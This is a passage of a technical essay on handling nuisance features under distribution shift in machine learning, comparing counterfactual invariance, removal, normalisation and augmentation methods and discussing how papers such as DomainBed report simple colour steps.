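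Counterfactual invariance is a stricter requirement, and an example adapted from Puli and colleagues shows how it can make predictions worse. A camera identifies the label correctly 90% of the time by day but only 50% of the time at night. Day and night are equally common, and the model also receives the time from a clock. The time of day has no effect on the label, so it is a nuisance. The best model assigns a probability of 90% to the camera's label by day and 50% to each label at night. Its accuracy is 70% and its log loss is 0.73 bits.

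This model satisfies NuRD's condition, because more information about the time would not improve its predictions. But its predictions change when night falls, so it is not counterfactually invariant. An invariant model would have to track the label equally well by day and at night. Since the camera provides no information at night, an invariant model can only give a constant prediction, with 50% accuracy and a log loss of 1 bit.

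In practice, NuRD loses this advantage. Training with the condition above could get stuck on features that contained only the nuisance and noise, so Puli and colleagues instead penalise $I([y, r(x)]; z)$, which discourages any dependence of the features on the nuisance. This penalty would also apply to the clock.

### Whether the label causes the input

Designers can't check counterfactual invariance directly, because they can't see how the writer of a review would have written it in a different mood. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that designers can test on ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the input or vice versa.

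With handwriting, the label causes the input, since the writer decides on a 7 and then draws it. Suppose 90% of 7s and 10% of 1s are blue, both digits are equally common, and a model reads their shapes perfectly. It answers 7 for 90% of blue digits and 10% of black ones. Its answers therefore correlate with colour even though it ignores colour. Among the 7s alone, it gives the same answer for both inks. The condition to test is independence within each label:

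$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y.$$

With helpful votes, the input causes the label, since shoppers read the review before they vote. Suppose book reviews are more positive than others and receive helpful votes more easily, and a model judges reviews only by their detail, which is unrelated to sentiment. Its predictions are then independent of sentiment overall, but not among reviews voted helpful, where a vague review is likely to be about a book and therefore likely positive. The condition to test in this case is overall independence, $f(X) \perp Z$.

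Independence within each label can also be the right condition if the correlation instead comes from how someone selected the data, for example by including only products with many reviews.

Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT with a penalty on either overall dependence or dependence within each label. In one test they changed the spelling of "the" and "a" in product reviews so that it correlated with the star rating. The rating causes the text in these reviews, because reviewers write to explain their scores. Changing the spelling flipped 1.4% of predictions with the within-label penalty and 2.8% with the best setting of the overall penalty. On reviews with natural wording where the label also caused the text, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

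This theory also fits TC-LEACE's better results on the chest-tube images. Disease causes the X-ray image, so the comparison should be within each diagnosis, as it is in TC-LEACE but not in LEACE.

Even with the right penalty, invariance can discard useful information. Enthusiastic reviewers give extra detail, which may make their reviews more helpful in every shop, but a counterfactually invariant model can't use that detail. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a model therefore doesn't always have the best worst-case performance across domains.

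### When all features beat the causal ones

A designer who doesn't know what will change might keep only the features that cause the label, hoping that they influence it in the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea on 16 tabular datasets. They sorted the features into causes, arguable causes, effects of the label and other correlated features. Models that used all the features did better than models restricted to causes or arguable causes, both in the training domain and in new ones (described in Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025, *When Shift Happens*).

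The full models could use the causes as well as all the other features. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reuses Nastl and Hardt's lists of causes for six datasets and notes that an ordinary rule learner sometimes selects causes too, because they can be good predictors.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the features and the label. In their simulation, the outcome rises with a feature $x$ within every environment, but the average of a hidden variable differs between environments. A model trained on the pooled data with only $x$ learns that the outcome falls as $x$ rises. Training with IRM produces a similar error. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden variable improves predictions in new environments, whether or not that feature is a cause. The added feature has the same role as $x_2$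 in the noise-cancelling example.

The result is good evidence against keeping only the known causes of a label. That rule would make little sense for images anyway, because it would remove the shape of a handwritten 7, which is an effect of the label.

The study of 16 tasks is much weaker evidence against removing a single feature that the designer expects to change than against restricting a model to causes. That restriction removes many features at once, including stable ones. If the removed features' relation to the label changes only slightly between domains, removing them hurts performance more than it helps. An average over ordinary tasks is also little guide to cases where the relation reverses completely, as it does for colour in the digit test. But the study still suggests keeping a feature unless there is a particular reason to distrust it.

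### Can it be removed cleanly?

After removal, other features may still reveal the nuisance, as tissue slides can reveal the hospital even after stain normalisation.

Masking part of an image also fails when the nuisance feature affects the rest of the image. Puli and colleagues combined chest X-rays from two collections so that 90% of the pneumonia images came from one and 90% of the healthy images from the other, then reversed these proportions in the test. A model trained in the standard way scored 37%, worse than guessing. Keeping only the lungs would not have solved the problem, because a scanner leaves traces across the whole image.

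NuRD instead used the border of the image, which contains no lung tissue, to represent the nuisance. Accuracy rose to 61%. The border probably captures only some of the differences between the collections, and the rest can still mislead the model.

*Skin Deep Unlearning*, a study of software that detects melanoma in photographs of skin, describes the practical difficulties of masking. It considers two nuisances, the ink that doctors use to mark a suspicious spot and the rulers they place beside it. Winkler and colleagues had earlier compared photographs of 130 spots with and without ink, and found that a network did worse when ink was present. Cropping out the ink helped, but an experienced dermatologist had to do it to avoid losing important information, and cropping cannot separate the ink from the spot when one lies on the other. Automatic segmentation can introduce errors of its own,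 and it discards surrounding skin that networks may use.

The study therefore left the images unchanged and penalised internal features that revealed ink or rulers. It reports notably less bias, although the best penalty varied between tasks. To make the bias strong enough to study, the researchers removed images of harmless spots with ink from the training data and duplicated images of cancerous spots with ink.

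A designer can check whether a nuisance feature has been fully removed by training a second model to predict it from the processed images. When the label causes the input, the check should compare images with the same label. Otherwise, if most 7s are blue, a digit's shape will predict its original colour even after all the colour has been removed. The second model should be non-linear and tested on new data, because the chest-tube and CelebA experiments show how much a linear check can miss. If it does better than chance, the images still contain information about the nuisance that the main model could use, though it may not.

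### Destroying the signal to find the nuisance

If the nuisance is hard to isolate, it may be easier to destroy the part of the input that should determine the answer. *Nuisances via Negativa* calls this a semantic corruption. For example, cutting a photograph of a bird into patches and shuffling them breaks up the bird's shape but leaves much of the water or grass in the background recognisable. If a model trained on the shuffled photographs still predicts the type of bird better than chance, it is presumably using the background.

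The method also works on text. In one standard task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence is hidden, the model can do better than chance only by using clues such as the word "not", which is common in the contradictions. Other ways to corrupt the input are to shuffle short sequences of words or filter out some of an image's frequencies.

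Methods that need a record of the nuisance can then use the corrupted inputs instead. NuRD replaces $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid z)$ in its weights with the probabilities predicted from the corrupted inputs. A waterbird on water gets a low weight because its label is easy to predict from the background, while a waterbird on land gets a high weight. The paper reports better results than standard training achieved at classifying the bird photographs and sentence pairs and at detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays. NuRD and two other methods did about as well with corrupted inputs as with recorded nuisances.

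The corruption has to destroy the signal but preserve the nuisance, and the success of BagNets with small patches suggests that shuffling may leave some of the signal intact. If a model recognises feathers in the shuffled patches, the weights will also discourage the final model from using feathers. The paper's guarantee reflects this, because its bound on the error in the weighted data grows with the gap between predictions from the corrupted input and predictions from the nuisance itself.

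Some outside knowledge of this kind is necessary. *Nuisances via Negativa* proves that for any learning algorithm that receives only inputs and labels from a single setting, there is a set of possible settings where one model would reach 90% accuracy in all of them, but the algorithm does no better than 50% in at least one. The proof constructs two sets of settings that have the same training data but require incompatible models, so the algorithm must fail on one of the sets.

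### Choosing between the methods

Removal is the best choice when the feature adds little information to the rest of the input and a known operation deletes it completely. Colour meets both conditions in digit recognition, as does surface colour for a robot that grasps objects by shape. Removal needs no data from the new setting and no special training, and the model cannot start using the feature later.

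Normalisation is more suitable when software can accurately estimate a nuisance that is mixed with useful information. It is also an option for users who can't retrain a model, though they should compare results with and without normalisation.

Randomisation requires the designer to imitate the change, but not to estimate the nuisance in each new image. It also seems safer when the designer is unsure what will change. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. General augmentations, which apply standard image edits at random, did best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods designed for distribution shift.

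Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others. Ye and colleagues had found little such overlap in an earlier comparison. However, Jeon and colleagues left out methods that use knowledge of the coming shift, so they didn't compare general augmentation with a targeted method such as stain jitter.

Equivariance suits features that some later task may need, if the designer can describe exactly how they change. If a nuisance feature helps the model interpret another measurement, as $x_2$ and the clock do, the designer should keep it as an input and train on data in which its relation to the label varies.

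Greyscale conversion is easy to test by training one model with colour and one without, then comparing their in-distribution accuracy. If the accuracy is about the same, removing colour does little harm. If it is much lower without colour, as it was for the digits, the model may have lost either useful information or a spurious correlation. The designer needs data from another setting or knowledge of the task to determine which.

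## Why simple removals are reported as minor details

In their survey of reinforcement learning, Kirk and colleagues write that simple changes such as removing colour "tend not to be worthy of separate papers", although they matter in real applications. Consistent with this, the passage cites papers for about a dozen other ways to build task knowledge into an agent, including IDAAC and AttentionAgent, but none for removing colour. The remark is their impression from reading the literature closely, and they give no count to support it.

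### Where colour steps appear in papers

Well-known papers tend to mention their handling of colour only in passing. Mnih and colleagues describe converting DQN's input frames to greyscale as preprocessing, and Doersch and colleagues present colour dropping as a fix for a shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports a greyscale result but labels it an oracle. *Learning to Augment via Implicit Differentiation for Domain Generalization* (2022) groups colour changes with flips and rotations as "naive data augmentation".

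The colour step is especially easy to miss in DomainBed, a software testbed that compares methods for unfamiliar domains under the same conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced it with nine methods and seven datasets. On the five datasets not based on MNIST, every method trains with random crops, horizontal flips, random colour jitter, and conversion to greyscale with probability 0.1. The paper lists these augmentations under its implementation choices. Someone who reads only the results tables would not learn that standard training also used randomised colour on these datasets.

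In the published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) extended the comparison to fourteen methods. They call these augmentations increasingly standard and cite ten other papers in support. Those citations are limited evidence of how common the augmentations are, and they don't show how many of the ten papers examined the effect of using them.

The published version also tests standard training with and without the augmentations, using a smaller and a larger network. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains, first without augmentation and then with it.

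| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 75.8 → 75.8 | 78.6 → 77.5 |
| PACS | 79.6 → 79.1 | 83.2 → 85.5 |
| Office-Home | 61.0 → 60.0 | 67.7 → 66.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 35.0 → 40.0 | 41.5 → 46.1 |
| DomainNet | 35.8 → 35.3 | 41.4 → 40.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz put the average benefit at 0.5 points, but their averages match the figures in the table only if they include the two MNIST datasets, which received no augmentation. Over the five datasets in the table, the average benefit is 0.6 points for the smaller network and 0.8 for the larger one. Results on Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs, improved by about five points with either network, while most other results got slightly worse.

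The experiment turns all the augmentations on or off together, so it doesn't show what the colour steps contributed. It probably also understates the value of augmentation, because both networks had already trained on augmented ImageNet photographs.

### Reviewers look for novelty

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argue that peer review in machine learning favours technical novelty. They suggest that researchers respond by emphasising complex models and elaborate mathematics, even though many advances come from data preprocessing, tuning or a better formulation of the problem. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that one of his papers needed more equations. Greyscale conversion takes one line of code, so it offers reviewers very little technical novelty or complexity.

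In one of the essay's examples, Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of improvements that earlier papers had attributed to new network architectures, and found that the improvements came from better tuning. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence about why colour steps get so little attention. None of the essay's examples concerns removing a nuisance feature, and Lipton and Steinhardt wrote it to start a discussion at a workshop. They say it is not a full or balanced account and that the causes of the trends are uncertain. Novelty also doesn't explain why Arjovsky and colleagues, who did test a greyscale model, set it apart from the methods they were comparing.

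### Withholding knowledge on purpose

Research on general methods has good reason to exclude a model whose designer already knows which feature is unreliable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call too much prior knowledge "off-limits" on synthetic datasets, and they use no augmentation on either MNIST dataset.

The effect of this rule can be calculated for Colored MNIST. DomainBed tests on each of the dataset's three environments in turn and trains on the other two. In two of the three tests, the training data include the reversed environment, which roughly cancels the correlation between colour and label, so the most accurate classifier on the training data uses shape and scores 75%. In the third, the reversed environment is the test environment, so the most accurate classifier on the training data uses colour and scores 10%. The average is 53%.

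For their 2021 results, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using only data from the training environments. Thirteen of the fourteen methods averaged between 51.4% and 52.1%, and the other averaged 56.2%. An ideal greyscale model would average 75% without discovering anything. Ranking it first among discovery methods would be misleading, so "oracle" is a fair label for it.

A designer with a particular task, by contrast, can rely on assumptions specific to that task. In his thesis, Arjovsky looks for assumptions that real problems approximately satisfy and that are strong enough to improve results. The assumption that colour doesn't matter meets both conditions for reading handwritten digits. General methods also rest on assumptions, and the main difference is that those are meant to work for many tasks.

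Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept this distinction, since they think it sensible to use prior knowledge on datasets whose domains arise naturally. They describe augmentation as "feature removal" and write that performance on new domains should improve if the practitioner is lucky enough to choose augmentations that cancel the spurious correlations. A designer who knows what will change depends less on luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open how to choose augmentations for a given problem, and the discussion section of the published version no longer contains this passage.

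### Domain knowledge as something to outgrow

Reinforcement-learning researchers have another reason to prefer general methods. DeepMind's program AlphaGo relied on human games and features designed for Go. Its successor AlphaZero used neither, played Go better, and also learned chess and shogi.

In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to Atari agents. They replaced several hand-designed components, including DQN's preprocessing, with ones that adapt during training. The new agent received full-resolution colour frames one at a time and used a recurrent network to remember earlier ones. Across 57 games, it did better than an agent with the usual preprocessing.

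Colour, resolution, the number of frames and the type of network all changed together, so this result doesn't show that greyscale had been holding agents back. One hand-designed component, clipping rewards to a fixed range (typically −1 to 1), still worked clearly better than the adaptive alternative.

Hessel and colleagues then tested two agents on 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. The adaptive agent did much better on average than the one with the Atari components. But these tasks provide measurements rather than images, so greyscale played no part in the result. The experiment supports their argument that task-specific components can make an agent less adaptable, but it doesn't show whether greyscale has this effect. They also note that systematic studies of such components are rare, and that the effort behind them is often hidden because researchers reuse settings from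 earlier work.

### A step that helps one task may harm another

Researchers may also say little about a colour step because its effect depends so much on the task. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models, in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2022). Colour jitter was essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, which show simple coloured objects, but reduced performance on the tissue slides of Camelyon17.

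On the same slides, ordinary colour jitter with blur helped in tests by Tomar and colleagues, and stain jitter helped in tests by Gao and colleagues. The studies used different training data and altered the images in different ways. The strength of the jitter may also matter. *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (Aminbeidokhti, 2024) notes that augmentation that is too strong can hurt performance or introduce unexpected biases, so choosing it by hand takes domain knowledge and validation. A paper that reports only that it used colour jitter omits the details needed to explain such a disagreement.

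But more elaborate methods also depend on the task, so this can't be the main reason that simple steps get less space. Wiles and colleagues found no method that was best on every dataset and kind of shift. Results even changed with the choice of label. On dSprites, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape.

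### Simple interventions that became papers

Some papers do focus on a simple change of appearance. Tellez and colleagues wrote a whole paper on stain augmentation and normalisation, and *Planckian Jitter* is about a more realistic way to vary colours. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* presents a simple form of style transfer that takes little compute, then tests how much existing methods add to it. In their review of a hundred articles, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat data augmentation as one of four main strategies for handling new domains, alongside learning invariant features, sharing parameters and meta-learning.

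Tellez and colleagues supplemented their intervention with a large comparison across laboratories, and Gao and colleagues combined stain jitter with a theory of which features to randomise. Kirk and colleagues' remark therefore seems right about a one-line change on its own, but too pessimistic about simple interventions in general. Pathology researchers may be especially receptive to such interventions because laboratories already regard variation in staining as a practical problem.

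### What goes wrong when the step is a detail

Comparisons can omit an obvious baseline. Kihara and colleagues measured how well their networks coped with rotated hues but did not train one on greyscale images. In their 2025 comparison, Jeon and colleagues found that general augmentations did best, but they did not test targeted steps, so a designer can't tell whether one would have done better.

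A paper can also credit a gain to the wrong component. If Stracke and colleagues had not also tested greyscale alone, their contrast filter would have seemed to cause their night-time gains. Lipton and Steinhardt describe this problem more generally, writing that researchers propose several changes at once without testing them separately, which leads readers to believe that all of them are necessary.

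DomainBed revealed a similar problem in research on new domains. With careful tuning, standard training matched the best published results on average, and no other method beat it by more than one point. The main reason was probably network size, which earlier comparisons had neglected, rather than colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 added 3.7 points, far more than all the augmentations together.

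Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Wiles and colleagues conclude that researchers have made progress over standard training. Much of this disagreement seems to come from their different baselines. On photographs, every method in DomainBed, including standard training, starts from a pretrained network and uses augmentation. Wiles and colleagues count pretraining and augmentation as methods and compare them with a network that has neither. Both brought large gains in many cases, although pretraining did not always help on tissue slides or wildlife photographs. Methods designed for new domains were rarely much better than hand-chosen augmentation, which agrees with the DomainBed results.

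They advise trying hand-chosen augmentations first, provided these imitate part of how the data really vary. If that fails, they suggest training a network to generate the variations, which was the most consistent approach in their tests with spurious correlations. They usually chose models using validation data that matched the test distribution, so a designer without such data may see smaller gains.

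Designers who search the literature for a named method may well miss a step described only in an implementation paragraph, though none of these studies measured how often this happens.

### What a paper should report

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method for new domains come with a procedure for choosing its settings, and that researchers clearly label any result for which they used test data to choose them. The problems above suggest some additions for steps that remove or randomise a nuisance feature:

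- Describe the step exactly, including its strength, how often it applies, and whether it also applies when the model is in use. Greyscale conversion of every image is a different intervention from greyscale with probability 0.1 during training.
- Say why the feature is a nuisance for this task and how the researchers knew that it would change. If they learned this from the test data, the result is an oracle result.
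- Include a model that uses the simple step alone with standard training. In a comparison of discovery methods it can stand apart from the ranking, as the greyscale model does in the Colored MNIST results.
- Test the colour step separately from crops, flips and blur, and give every method in the comparison the same version of it.
- Give results for each dataset, with and without the shift. The DomainBed average of 0.5 points conceals a gain of about five points on the wildlife photographs.
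- Report cases in which the step did harm, since these help other designers to recognise tasks that need the feature.

Testing every component separately can take too much compute, and Lipton and Steinhardt accept that such tests are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. The 2021 comparison required training 58,000 models, so testing one more method to the same standard would have added about 4,000. Most papers report much smaller experiments, however, and a greyscale baseline for Colored MNIST takes only a few runs of a small network.

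A sentence or two would often be enough to report such a removal. Here is an invented example from a paper on sorting parcels: "We converted all images to greyscale in training and in use, because the new depot has different lamps. This raised accuracy at the new depot from 61% to 74% and did not change accuracy at the old one."
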